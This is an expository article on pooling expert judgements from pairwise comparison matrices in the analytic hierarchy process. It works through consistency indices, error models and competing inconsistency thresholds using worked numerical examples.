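# Aggregating expert judgements from pairwise comparisons: when individual consistency is enough to pool opinions and when it must be improved first

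## How pairwise comparisons become individual and group weights

Pairwise comparison assigns numbers to things that are hard to measure directly, such as the importance of competing goals or the severity of different risks. An analyst shows an expert two items at a time and asks which is greater and how many times greater it is. A calculation then turns the answers into weights, which are positive numbers that sum to 1 and express the relative size or importance of the items. Kułakowski, Pustelnik and Szybowski (2026), in *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values*, credit the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull with the first well-documented use of pairwise comparison and the psychologist Louis Thurstone with the first quantitative version. Most research on pooling such judgements concerns the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a decision method that Thomas Saaty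 developed in the 1970s.

Organisations often put the same questions to a whole panel, and some members contradict themselves. Crawford and Williams (1985), in *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, give the example of an expert who says that one object has twice the merit of a second, and that the second has three times the merit of a third. These answers imply that the first has six times the merit of the third, but when asked to compare those two directly, the expert says four. The organisation then has to decide whether to average this expert's answers with everyone else's, give them less weight, leave them out, or ask the expert again.

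### The matrix and its consistency

An expert who compares n items fills in a pairwise comparison matrix, a square table in which the entry a_ij is the expert's estimate of how many times item i exceeds item j. The table is reciprocal, meaning a_ji = 1/a_ij. If item 1 is twice item 2, then item 2 is half of item 1. The diagonal entries equal 1, so the expert only has to judge the n(n − 1)/2 pairs above the diagonal. In AHP, experts normally answer on Saaty's scale, which runs in whole numbers from 1 (equal) to 9 (absolutely more important), with reciprocals for the opposite direction.

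A matrix is consistent if a_ik = a_ij × a_jk for every three items i, j and k. This is true exactly when there is a set of weights w such that a_ij = w_i/w_j for every pair. If any triple fails, no set of weights fits all the answers, and the analyst has to use weights that fit them approximately.

The analyst could avoid inconsistency by asking for fewer comparisons. Six well-chosen comparisons are enough to fix the weights of seven items, while the full matrix has 21. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2018), in *A general formulation for some inconsistency indices of pairwise comparisons*, explain that analysts ask the additional questions to make the weights more robust, and accept that the answers will hardly ever be perfectly consistent. The scale also causes some inconsistency. An expert who judges item 1 to be three times item 2, and item 2 five times item 3, would need to answer 15 when comparing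 items 1 and 3, but the scale stops at 9. *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* (2026) describes complete consistency as rare when experts may use only the discrete levels of Saaty's scale. A small amount of inconsistency is therefore very weak evidence about an expert's competence.

Suppose three plots of land have areas in the ratio 4:2:1. A perfect judge would answer a12 = 2, a23 = 2 and a13 = 4. Expert A answers 1, 2 and 8. A's first two answers imply that plot 1 is twice the size of plot 3, but A's third answer is that it is eight times the size.

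### From one matrix to one set of weights

The simplest way to get weights out of A's answers is the row geometric mean. The analyst multiplies the entries in each row, takes the n-th root, and divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

w_i = (a_i1 × a_i2 × … × a_in)^(1/n) / (sum of the same expression over all rows)

A's rows are (1, 1, 8), (1, 1, 2) and (1/8, 1/2, 1). Their products are 8, 2 and 1/16, with cube roots of 2, 1.26 and 0.40. Dividing each root by their sum gives weights of roughly 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11, or 5.0:3.2:1. The method has a geometric justification, because the matrix built from these weights is the closest consistent matrix to A's own, measured by the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of the entries.

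Saaty's own method uses an eigenvector. In a consistent matrix, multiplying row i by the weights gives Σ_j (w_i/w_j) × w_j = n × w_i, so multiplying the matrix M by the vector w returns w scaled up by n. In the language of linear algebra, w is an eigenvector of M and n is its eigenvalue. When the answers do not quite fit together, Saaty keeps the same form of equation and solves

M w = λmax w

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. A theorem about matrices with positive entries guarantees that a solution with all weights positive exists. Saaty argues that small errors in the answers move the eigenvector only a little, so it should stay close to the weights that the expert would have given without those errors. Crawford and Williams reply that this argument does not single out the eigenvector. The row sums, or any single column of the matrix, also vary smoothly with the answers and also give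 the right weights when the answers are consistent. They prefer the row geometric mean because it follows from an explicit statistical model of how experts err.

In practice the two methods usually give similar weights, and with three items the weights are identical. For five cars that a prospective buyer compared quite inconsistently, Crawford and Williams report eigenvector weights of 0.038, 0.029, 0.524, 0.113 and 0.296, against 0.041, 0.031, 0.531, 0.113 and 0.284 from the row geometric mean. But the eigenvector can behave oddly with four or more items. In *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, Bozóki and Csató (2026) give a five-item matrix, well within Saaty's limit for acceptable inconsistency, in which the second item comes first with 38.96 per cent of the weight and the first item gets 36.57. If the analyst instead asks how many times *less* important each item is, and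 inverts the result, the first item comes first with 40.64 per cent against 36.42. The row geometric mean gives the same weights either way. It also passes the four other tests in the paper that the eigenvector fails, although Bozóki and Csató add that nobody really knows how often these failures matter in practice.

### Measuring inconsistency

The eigenvalue λmax has a second use. It equals n when the matrix is consistent and exceeds n otherwise, so the excess can serve as a measure of inconsistency. Saaty's consistency index divides that excess by n − 1:

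CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

The index means little without a benchmark, because matrices of different sizes produce different values. Saaty's benchmark is random answering. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) sets out the procedure: generate a large number of matrices, draw each entry above the diagonal independently from the 17 values on Saaty's scale with equal probability, and calculate CI for each. The average is the random index, RI. *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* lists these values:

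| Items (n) | Random index (RI) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 1.53 |
| 15 | 1.59 |

The consistency ratio is then CR = CI/RI. Despite the name, a higher ratio means less consistency. A ratio of 0 means perfect consistency, and a ratio of 1 means as much contradiction as random answers contain on average. Saaty's usual limit is 0.10, a tenth of the random average.

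For three items, λmax = 1 + x + 1/x, where x is the cube root of a13/(a12 × a23). For expert A, x is the cube root of 4, or 1.587, so λmax is 3.217 and CI is 0.109. CR is then 0.109/0.58, or about 0.19, so expert A fails the consistency check.

### Two routes to group weights

Expert B compares the same three plots and answers 4, 2 and 2. B's first two answers imply that plot 1 is eight times plot 3, but B's third answer makes it only twice plot 3. The mismatch is as large as A's but in the opposite direction, so B's CR is also about 0.19 and B fails the consistency check too.

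Suppose the analyst pools the two experts' judgements anyway. One method, aggregation of judgements, combines the two matrices entry by entry and derives weights from the result. The standard rule is to take the geometric mean, which for two experts is the square root of the product. This gives √(1 × 4) = 2 for a12, √(2 × 2) = 2 for a23, and √(8 × 2) = 4 for a13. These are the true ratios, and the pooled matrix is perfectly consistent.

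The geometric mean gives the same group judgement whichever way a comparison is phrased, while the arithmetic mean can give different ones. When plot 1 is compared with plot 2, A says 1 and B says 4, so the arithmetic mean is 2.5. If the comparison is reversed, A still says 1 and B says 1/4. The arithmetic mean is then 0.625, which makes plot 1 only 1.6 times plot 2. The geometric mean is 2 in the first direction and 1/2 in the other, so plot 1 is twice plot 2 either way.

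The mathematician János Aczél and Saaty proved a general result along these lines in 1983. Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, states its conditions for a rule that merges several experts' judgements of one pair:

- Separability: each judgement makes its own separate contribution to the result.
- Unanimity: if everyone gives the same answer, that is the group's answer.
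- Homogeneity: if everyone's ratio is u times as large, so is the group's.
- Reciprocity: if everyone's answer is inverted, so is the group's.

Only the geometric mean and the power means, a family that includes the arithmetic mean, satisfy separability, unanimity and homogeneity. Adding reciprocity rules out the power means, leaving only the geometric mean, even if reciprocity is required for just one set of judgements that are not all equal. A weighted version of the theorem allows experts to have unequal influence. The group judgement is then the product of the individual judgements, each raised to a power, with the powers summing to 1.

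Without the separability condition, the median would also qualify for a panel with an odd number of members, and it resists extreme answers far better than any mean does. None of the conditions concerns whether the judgements are true, so the theorem establishes that the geometric mean is a coherent way to combine ratios, but not that the ratios are worth combining.

The other route, aggregation of priorities, derives each expert's weights first and then averages them. *My part is bigger than yours* (2024) notes that the order of the two steps makes no difference if the analyst uses the row geometric mean to derive weights and the geometric mean to average across experts. On a logarithmic scale, both steps are arithmetic averages, one over the columns of a matrix and one over the experts, and these can be taken in either order. A's weights (0.55, 0.34, 0.11) and B's (0.58, 0.23, 0.18) also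 combine to 4:2:1.

The two routes give different results under other choices. Taking the arithmetic mean of A's and B's weights, for example, gives 3.87:1.97:1, a small difference in this case. *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (2023) advises against this practice altogether, because only the ratios between weights carry meaning and an arithmetic mean does not preserve them. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, accept either mean for weights, but recommend the geometric mean to anyone who wants to preserve the meaning of the ratios.

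When weights are derived by the eigenvector method, merging the experts' matrices first can even change the winner. Bozóki and Csató reproduce an example with two experts and five alternatives in which the eigenvector ranks the first alternative top for each expert, by 23.06 to 22.43 out of 100. If the matrices are merged first, the second alternative wins by 23.12 to 22.69. The row geometric mean ties the two alternatives for each expert and in the merged matrix. The margins are thin and the frequency of such reversals is unknown, but it is awkward for a group method to depend on the order of two steps when there is no strong reason to prefer either order.

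AHP studies usually have several criteria and sum the alternatives' weights across them, which adds a further complication. Forman and Peniwati construct a case with three people, two alternatives and three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, two people prefer the second alternative by 2 to 1, while the third prefers the first alternative by 99 to 1. The geometric mean is 2.91 in favour of the first alternative, so one extreme answer outweighs two moderate ones. The second criterion has the same pattern, but a different person gives the extreme answer. On the third, everyone prefers the second alternative by 9 to 1. Each person's overall weights favour the second alternative, but the pooled judgements favour the first. Pooling the three people's final weights instead avoids this reversal.

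They advise the analyst to merge judgements if the members act as one body and give up their separate positions, in which case it does not matter that no individual's ranking is preserved. If each member acts as an expert in his or her own right, they advise merging weights instead.

### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

Expert C answers 4, 2 and 8. These answers are perfectly consistent, since 4 × 2 = 8, so C's CR is 0. They give weights of 8:2:1, which double the true size of plot 1 relative to the other two.

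| | a12 | a23 | a13 | CR | Ratios of the derived weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.19 | 5.0 : 3.2 : 1 |
| Expert B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 3.2 : 1.3 : 1 |
| Expert C | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 : 2 : 1 |
| A and B pooled | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| A, B and C pooled | 2.5 | 2 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 : 2 : 1 |

Each of the three experts gets one comparison right and misses the other two by a factor of two. CR reflects only how consistent these errors are with one another. An analyst who enforced the 0.10 limit would therefore discard A and B and keep C, which gives the worst result possible from this panel.

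The literature does not always distinguish between consistency, agreement and accuracy. Consistency is whether one expert's answers fit together. Agreement, which some authors call compatibility or consensus, is how close different experts' answers are to one another. Accuracy is how close the derived weights are to the true ones. A and B are inconsistent and disagree by a factor of four on two of the three comparisons, yet their average is exactly right. Two experts who both answered like C would be consistent and in full agreement, but their average would be as wrong as either alone.

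*Dispersion of group judgments* treats agreement as a condition for a decision that the members will accept: their judgements should not scatter too widely around the geometric mean, and their individual weights should be compatible with the group's. Neither condition involves CR. Accuracy is defined only where there is a true answer, as there is for areas and distances. There is arguably no true answer for the importance of safety relative to cost, so an analyst can at most hope to recover what the experts would say on careful reflection.

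The example proves that inconsistent experts *can* average to the truth, but not that they usually do, since A's and B's errors were chosen to cancel. *Boundary properties of the inconsistency of pairwise comparisons in group decisions* (Brunelli and Fedrizzi, 2018) gives a case in which the same averaging hides the experts' inconsistency. One expert rates item 1 at nine times item 3, item 3 at nine times item 2, and item 2 at nine times item 1, so the judgements are circular. Another expert reverses each of these judgements. The geometric mean of their matrices is a matrix of ones, which is perfectly consistent and rates all three items equal, but this is not evidence that the items are equal. Brunelli and Fedrizzi conclude that anyone who uses consistency to judge experts' competence has to test the original matrices, because the pooled matrix can be perfectly consistent even when the originals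 are not.

### A model of judgement error

To say when averaging should help, one needs an assumption about where the errors come from. The usual model works with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. Let θ_i be the logarithm of item i's true weight. Then

ln a_ij = θ_i − θ_j + ε_ij

where ε_ij is the judgement error, the difference between the logarithm of the stated ratio and that of the true one. Its standard deviation is written σ. Crawford and Williams assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed on this logarithmic scale, with mean zero and equal variance. Under those assumptions the row geometric mean is the maximum likelihood estimate of the true weights, the set of weights under which the observed answers are most probable. Kułakowski and colleagues write the model as an ordinary linear regression, with the comparisons as data points and the logarithms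 of the weights as the coefficients. In that form it extends naturally to a panel: every expert's answers go into one pool of observations, and each expert can have a different σ.

Under this model, an inconsistency measure detects the combined error around a triangle of items. In the sum ln a12 + ln a23 − ln a13, the θs cancel, leaving ε12 + ε23 − ε13. This sum is −2 ln 2 for A, +2 ln 2 for B, and zero for C, because C's two errors offset each other. Brunelli and Fedrizzi show that five well-known inconsistency indices score such triangles and combine the scores. CR is calculated from the eigenvalue instead, but it is also zero for C.

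Independent noise is the least harmful kind of error. It comes from slips, lapses of attention and rounding to the nearest step on the scale, and it varies from answer to answer. It tends to produce contradictions, which raise CR. Fitting the weights removes part of the noise, because no set of weights can reproduce a contradiction. In A's answers, fitting removes two thirds of the total squared error, and the remaining third reaches the weights. With pure noise and n items, an average of 2/n of the squared error reaches the weights, which is the statistical reason to ask 21 questions when six would be enough. Averaging across experts reduces the remaining error further as the panel grows.

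Shared bias is an error that all or most members make in the same direction. If everyone on a panel of risk assessors has just read about the same accident, they may all rate that hazard too high, and averaging fifty of their ratings gives the same overestimate as averaging five. The model as Crawford and Williams state it excludes shared bias because it assumes that errors have a mean of zero.

An expert's errors can also be consistent with one another. An expert who misjudges an item by the same factor in every comparison, as C does with plot 1, adds a term of the form η_i − η_j to each answer, where η_i is the expert's error about item i. These terms cancel around every triangle, as the θs do, and leave λmax unchanged, so no inconsistency measure can detect them. All of the squared error goes into the weights. Habitual exaggeration has the same effect. Brunelli and Fedrizzi note that raising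 every entry of a consistent matrix to the same power yields another consistent matrix, so an expert who squares every ratio turns 4:2:1 into 16:4:1 with a CR of 0. A varied panel can dilute such an error if only one expert makes it, but if all of them do, it is also a shared bias, and neither a consistency check nor averaging will remove it.

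## The case for requiring consistent judgements before pooling

Suppose an expert rates one risk as three times as large as another, but the expert's other answers imply that it is smaller. At least one answer must be wrong, and no calculation can show which. Researchers who insist on consistency see such contradictions as a sign of carelessness or ignorance. In *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties*, Rutka and Smarzewski (2026) describe comparison matrices that are not sufficiently consistent as "meaningless and unreliable for a decision maker". They want the expert to repair such a matrix or the analyst to leave it out.

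*Determining adequate consistency levels for aggregation of expert estimates* (Tsyganok, Olenko and colleagues, 2024) compares an average of contradictory estimates to the average body temperature of the patients in a hospital. If some patients have a fever and the others are dangerously cold, the mean may be a healthy 37 degrees even though no patient has that temperature. The same problem applies to a single expert, because the extra comparisons in a full matrix imply several estimates of each weight, and deriving one set of weights averages them.

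Saaty himself was more cautious. In *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, Saaty (1977) calls consistency necessary but not sufficient for representing a real problem with a scale. He warns that improving consistency only makes the ratios look more like logically related answers than random ones, and does not bring the answer closer to the real-life solution. Expert Choice, a software firm that Saaty co-founded, compares consistency to body temperature. A normal temperature does not prove that someone is healthy, but 104 degrees Fahrenheit shows that something is wrong.

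On this reading, a consistency check can reveal bad judgements, but passing it does not show that the judgements are good. The check is still useful because the analyst can find contradictions without knowing the true weights. It has to come before pooling because the pooled judgements are never more inconsistent than those of the least consistent expert, and they can look fully consistent even when individual experts contradict themselves. It is difficult to decide how much inconsistency is too much.

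### Where the 0.10 limit comes from

Saaty's limit of 0.10 is a rule of thumb. According to Expert Choice, he thought people need some inconsistency to learn new things but should be about ten times more consistent than inconsistent. This argument gives no reason to choose 0.10 rather than 0.05 or 0.20.

According to *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices*, Saaty first proposed 0.1 as a limit on CI, with no theoretical basis, and later applied it to CR instead. This made the test stricter for three items, where a CR of 0.10 means a CI of only 0.058, and more lenient for ten, where it means a CI of 0.149. In 1994 Saaty lowered the limit to 0.05 for three items and 0.08 for four, and kept 0.10 for larger matrices.

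Dividing by the random index is meant to make matrices of different sizes comparable, but it is unclear whether it does. *Size independence* proposes checking an index by removing each item in turn, calculating the index for each smaller matrix, and comparing the average of these values with the index of the full matrix. The two should be equal because the same person gave all the answers. An index that averages the contradiction over all triples of items meets this condition exactly.

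The same error produces a lower CR when there are more items. Suppose an expert rates all items equal, except for one pair, where the expert answers 9. CR is 0.15 with five items, just over 0.10 with six, 0.08 with seven and 0.04 with ten, so with ten items the error easily passes Saaty's test. Koczkodaj and Szwarc (2013), in *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons*, prove more generally that however large the errors in the kind of matrix they study, the matrix passes the test if it has enough items. They conclude that measures based on the eigenvalue may be poor indicators of problems in the answers.

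This matters less if the aim is accurate weights. Saaty pointed out in 1977 that a few large errors affect the eigenvector less as the matrix grows. The same is true of the row geometric mean, since the answer of 9 multiplies the first item's row mean by 1.55 with five items but by only 1.25 with ten. As items are added, the error therefore becomes harder to detect but also distorts the weights less. Koczkodaj and Szwarc's objection still stands if the aim is to catch careless experts, because an analyst would want to know about an answer of 9 between two equal items.

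Any sharp limit also separates matrices that hardly differ. Bose (2025), in *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning*, gives two six-item matrices whose largest eigenvalues are 6.564 and 6.625. Their CRs are 0.091 and 0.101, so the first passes and the second fails. Bose also counts how often the ranking of two items in the full matrix reverses when only three items are considered. The matrix that passes has 13 reversals out of a possible 60, while the one that fails has four. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* acknowledges that applying a crisp rule to a fuzzy notion like "large inconsistency" is strange, but keeps the 10 per cent rule as an established standard.

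### How large an error the limit allows

A better way to judge the limit is to translate it into the size of the experts' errors. The geometric consistency index (GCI) makes this possible. Crawford and Williams proposed it along with their error model, and Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez (2003), in *The geometric consistency index*, worked out limits for it that match Saaty's. The analyst derives weights by the row geometric mean, calculates how far each answer lies from the ratio of the weights, and adds up the squares on a logarithmic scale:

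GCI = 2/((n − 1)(n − 2)) × Σ (ln a_ij − ln(w_i/w_j))², summed over all pairs i < j

The divisor is the residual degrees of freedom, as in ordinary regression. There are n(n − 1)/2 answers, and fitting the weights uses n − 1 degrees of freedom, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. GCI therefore estimates σ², the variance of the judgement errors. Its square root estimates σ, and e^σ is the factor by which a typical answer is too high or too low.

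| Items | GCI limit | Implied σ | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3147 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.3526 | 0.59 | 1.81 |
| 5 or more | 0.370 | 0.61 | 1.84 |

Saaty's limit allows large errors, although it has a reputation for strictness because many experts fail it. When the true ratio is 3, an expert at the limit for five items will typically answer between 1.6 and 5.5, and if the errors are normally distributed, about a third of the answers will fall outside that range.

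Sources disagree about which CR these limits correspond to. *Dynamic Thresholds of Geometric Consistency Index Associated with Pairwise Comparison Matrix* (Lin, Kou and colleagues, 2022) lists them beside Saaty's 1994 limits, which suggests that a GCI of 0.3147 is equivalent to a CR of 0.05 and 0.3526 to a CR of 0.08. But the paper's conversion formula, GCI ≈ 2n/(n − 2) × CI, implies that both correspond to a CR of about 0.10. For three items, the formula makes GCI six times CI. With an RI of about 0.52, the value from simulations larger than Saaty's, a CR of 0.10 means a CI of 0.052 and a GCI of 0.31. The same calculation for four items matches 0.3526 to a CR of about 0.10. Saaty's stricter limits would correspond to a GCI of about 0.16 for three items and 0.28 for four, or typical error factors of 1.49 and 1.70.

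GCI is a very rough estimate when there are few items. Three items provide only one independent check, so under the error model an expert whose σ is twice the limit still passes 38 per cent of the time. With seven items there are 15 checks, and the same expert almost never passes.

The three experts who compared the plots of land made equally large errors, with a root mean square of 0.57 on the logarithmic scale (a factor of 1.76), almost exactly the limit for three items. But the GCI is 0.64, twice the limit, for experts A and B, and zero for expert C.

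Lin and colleagues replace the fixed limits with a significance test. The analyst first sets the average level of inconsistency that is acceptable in an expert, as a fraction k of the random index. A matrix then fails only if its GCI is too far above that level to be explained by chance. With k = 0.1, five items and a 5 per cent significance level, their formulas give a limit of about 0.68 instead of 0.37, which spares some experts a needless revision. But the analyst still has to choose k, and a k of 0.1 is no better justified than a CR of 0.10.

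### Tying the limit to the accuracy required

Tsyganok and colleagues object that earlier consistency thresholds depend on the size of the matrix but not on how reliable the result has to be. A rough ranking of priorities can tolerate more error than the division of a budget. Tsyganok and colleagues therefore ask the analyst to decide how far the weights may deviate from the true ones, and derive the required consistency from that limit. An expert whose judgements are not consistent enough should revise them only until they reach the threshold, since pursuing perfect consistency would waste expensive time.

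Their method depends on breaking the matrix into spanning trees. A spanning tree is a set of comparisons that connects all the items without forming a loop. It contains n − 1 comparisons, just enough to fix the weights and too few to contradict one another. Expert A's matrix has three spanning trees:

| Comparisons used | Ratios of the weights | Weight of plot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a12 = 1 and a23 = 2 | 2 : 2 : 1 | 0.40 |
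| a12 = 1 and a13 = 8 | 8 : 8 : 1 | 0.47 |
| a23 = 2 and a13 = 8 | 8 : 2 : 1 | 0.73 |

The combinatorial method derives a set of weights from every tree and averages them. If the average is a geometric mean, A's weights are 5.0:3.2:1, the same as the row geometric mean gives, and the two methods are equivalent for all complete matrices. The number of trees grows quickly: three items have three trees, five have 125, and seven have 16,807.

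The trees also provide a measure of consistency. Plot 1 has three estimated weights in A's matrix, 0.40, 0.47 and 0.73, and Tsyganok and colleagues call such a set of estimates a spectrum. For each item, they add up a function of the distances between every pair of estimates and compare the total with the largest value it could take:

I = 1 − (total for the observed estimates)/(largest possible total)

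The spectral consistency index of the matrix is the lowest value of I among its items. If all the trees agree, every distance is zero and the index is 1. Unlike CR, it rises as the answers become more consistent.

They find the threshold by simulation, in five steps:

1. They choose true weights for five items, in the ratio 1 : 1.73 : 3 : 5.20 : 9, so that each item is √3 times the one before. These weights give a perfectly consistent matrix.
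2. They raise or lower the entries of that matrix by a fraction δ, which represents the expert's relative error.
3. For each δ, they search for the combination of increases and decreases that pushes the derived weights furthest from the true ones. The resulting deviation is Δ.
4. For the same δ, they search for the combination that makes the spectral index as low as possible.
5. They match the two results. If the analyst can accept a deviation of Δ, they find the δ that could cause it and use the lowest index for that δ as the threshold.

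Both searches use a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection. The program starts with a population of candidate matrices, picks two at random and combines them into a third, which replaces the worst candidate. It also makes occasional random changes. In step 3 the best candidate is the one with the largest deviation, and in step 4 it is the one with the lowest index. Five items have only ten comparisons, which gives 1,024 combinations of increases and decreases, so the program can check its answer by trying them all. The genetic algorithm is needed for larger matrices.

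The results are as follows:

| Largest acceptable deviation (Δ) | Required spectral index |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 |
| 15% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.87 |
| 30% | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.76 |

Tsyganok and colleagues also fit a straight line, I = 96.5 − 0.38Δ, with both quantities in per cent, which matches the table to within about two points. The conference version of their paper omits the minus sign, which would make the required consistency rise as the accuracy requirement falls.

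This improves on 0.10 because the analyst can now say what the threshold is for. But meeting the threshold does not guarantee that an expert's errors are no larger than δ. The threshold is the lowest index that errors of size δ can produce, so an expert who scores below it must have made at least one larger error. An expert who scores above it may have made errors of any size, since large errors can also produce a high index.

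The reasoning fails because the two searches find different matrices, so the errors that distort the weights most are not the ones that reduce consistency most. With three items, the weight of item 1 rises most when the expert overstates both a12 and a13. These two errors cancel around the triangle and leave no contradiction. The index falls most when the expert overstates a12 and a23 but understates a13, because all three errors then add up.

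Expert C makes the harmful kind of error by doubling both a12 and a13. All three of C's spanning trees give 8:2:1, so the spectral index is 1 and C meets every threshold in the table, including the one for a 10 per cent deviation. Yet C's weight for plot 1 is 27 per cent too high, and the weights for the other two plots are 36 per cent too low. Expert A is far less consistent, but A's weights are off by 4, 21 and 24 per cent.

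C's errors are larger than the 50 per cent that the simulation covers, but smaller errors lead to the same result. If an expert overrates the smallest of the simulation's five items by half in all four of its comparisons and answers everything else correctly, the matrix is perfectly consistent and the index is 1. But the weight of that item is 46 per cent too high.

The numbers in the table also come from a narrow simulation. Tsyganok and colleagues use one set of true weights, one number of items and one way of deriving weights, although they cite earlier experiments in which other true weights made little difference to the deviations. They stop at errors of 50 per cent, which they consider realistic. When an expert at Saaty's limit overstates a ratio, the error is typically 75 to 84 per cent, so the table does not cover many of the experts who pass the usual test. The simulation also models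 only one expert at a time. Averaging across a panel might remove much of the error that the threshold is meant to prevent.

### Tying the limit to the size of the panel

Rutka and Smarzewski worry instead that someone who answers at random will pass the check by luck. This becomes more likely as the number of experts grows, so they make the limit stricter for larger panels.

They use an index that the computer scientist Waldemar Koczkodaj introduced in 1993. For three items it compares the direct answer a13 with the indirect one, a12 × a23, and divides the smaller by the larger:

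K = 1 − min(a13/(a12 × a23), (a12 × a23)/a13)

K is 0 for consistent answers and approaches 1 as the contradiction grows. A's direct answer is 8 and the indirect one is 2, so K is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. B also scores 0.75, and C scores 0. In a larger matrix, K is the value for the worst triple, so a single bad answer among many good ones still makes K high, whereas CR can stay low.

A limit of 0.1 on Koczkodaj's index (K) is far stricter than a limit of 0.10 on Saaty's consistency ratio (CR). *On Saaty's and Koczkodaj's inconsistencies of pairwise comparison matrices* (Bozóki and Rapcsák, 2008) shows that for three items, each value of one index corresponds to exactly one value of the other. The definitions imply that a CR of 0.10 corresponds to a K of about 0.63, and a K of 0.1 to a CR of about 0.001.

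Suppose there are m experts, and a random matrix meets the consistency limit with probability P. If everyone answered at random, the expected number who passed would be m × P. Rutka and Smarzewski recommend the most lenient limit that keeps this number below 1.

For three items, they assume that a random respondent picks each of the three answers between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The respondent passes a limit of ε if a13 lies between (1 − ε) × a12 × a23 and a12 × a23/(1 − ε). For small ε this interval is about 2ε × a12 × a23 wide. The product of two such random numbers averages 1/4, so the chance of passing is about ε/2. The exact formula is

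P = ε + ((1 − ε)/2) × ln(1 − ε)

At ε = 0.1 this gives 0.1 + 0.45 × (−0.1054) = 0.0526. The expected number of random passes is just under 1 with 19 experts but 1.05 with 20, so a panel of 20 needs a stricter limit of about 0.095. The limit falls to about 0.039 for a panel of 50 and about 0.02 for a panel of 100.

The same formula shows a serious weakness in Saaty's limit when there are only three items. A K of 0.63 would pass about 45 per cent of these random respondents, so passing is hardly evidence that a respondent answered carefully.

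The numbers depend heavily on what "random" means. Answers between 0 and 1 never rate the first item of a pair above the second. Rutka and Smarzewski also give a formula for wider ranges. If the answers lie between 0 and 9, the chance of passing at the 0.1 limit falls to 0.032, so panels of 20 and 31 could both keep that limit. On Saaty's scale, only 97 of the 4,913 possible sets of three answers pass. That is about 2 per cent, which would be low enough for a panel of 50.

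Many careful experts also fail under this rule. Take an expert whose σ is 0.2, so that a typical answer is off by about 20 per cent, far better than Saaty's limit requires. If this expert can answer with any number, the chance of passing a limit of 0.1 with three items is only 24 per cent. The analyst would lose three quarters of the good experts in order to exclude 95 per cent of the random ones. This is worthwhile only if random answering is common, and the rule is designed as if the whole panel might be doing it. Some random respondents could still pass. If 19 people answered at random, the chance that at least one would pass is 64 per cent.

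The conflict largely disappears with more items. Seven items have 35 triples, but it is possible to choose seven triples that include every pair exactly once, known as a Steiner triple system. Rutka and Smarzewski calculate K from these seven alone. Since no two of them share a comparison, a random respondent passes all seven with probability P⁷, which is about one in a billion at a limit of 0.1. A panel of 20 could then relax the limit to about 0.8 and still expect less than one random pass. Even contradictions as large as A's and B's would be acceptable at that limit. A panel that compares seven items therefore does not need a strict limit if it only wants to catch random answers, although an index based on seven triples will miss contradictions that appear only in the other 28.

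### Realistic and incomplete matrices

Saaty, like Rutka and Smarzewski, defines acceptable inconsistency by comparison with people who answer at random. Bose argues that this is the wrong comparison because experts think about their answers, and that thresholds should come from matrices that resemble real ones.

To create such matrices, Bose drew a set of weights at random and calculated the true ratio for each pair. Bose then picked the simulated expert's answer at random from the five whole numbers on Saaty's scale closest to that ratio. Bose generated 20,000 matrices for each size from 4 to 12 items. Only 8.5 per cent of them met Saaty's limit. The share fell from 28 per cent for four items to 7.4 per cent for seven and 0.3 per cent for twelve.

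Bose takes these figures as a refutation of CR, but they depend on how noisy the simulated experts are. When the true ratio is 1.2, for example, the five closest numbers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the expert is as likely to answer 5 as 1. The typical error for such a pair is a factor of about 2.6, well above what Saaty's limit allows, so a supporter of the limit could reply that these matrices should be rejected. The simulation does show how quickly the pass rate falls as items are added, even though the rule for generating errors stays the same.

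Bose's alternative test uses the share of ranking reversals and the size of the largest one. A clustering algorithm divides the simulated matrices into two groups by these measures, and Bose labels the group with fewer reversals as consistent. Bose then trains a statistical model to predict the labels from the same measures and the number of items. The model accepts 58 per cent of the matrices and matches the labels 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for CR. This high agreement is not evidence of better weights, because the labels were derived from measures that the model also uses as inputs. Bose never compares the derived weights with the true ones, although the simulation starts from known weights.

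Random matrices remain the benchmark in research on incomplete matrices, in which experts skip some comparisons to save time. Researchers usually measure the inconsistency of an incomplete matrix by filling the gaps with the values that minimise CI. The matrix therefore looks more consistent than it would if the expert had answered every question. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) points out that the ordinary limit accepts more incomplete matrices than Saaty intended, and that the excess grows with the number of gaps.

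The remedy is a smaller random index. For n items and m missing comparisons, a good approximation is

RI(n, m) ≈ (1 − 2m/((n − 1)(n − 2))) × RI(n)

The fraction comes from counting independent checks. A complete matrix has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 of them, the same number that appears in GCI, and each missing answer removes one. The random index shrinks in proportion to the number of checks that remain.

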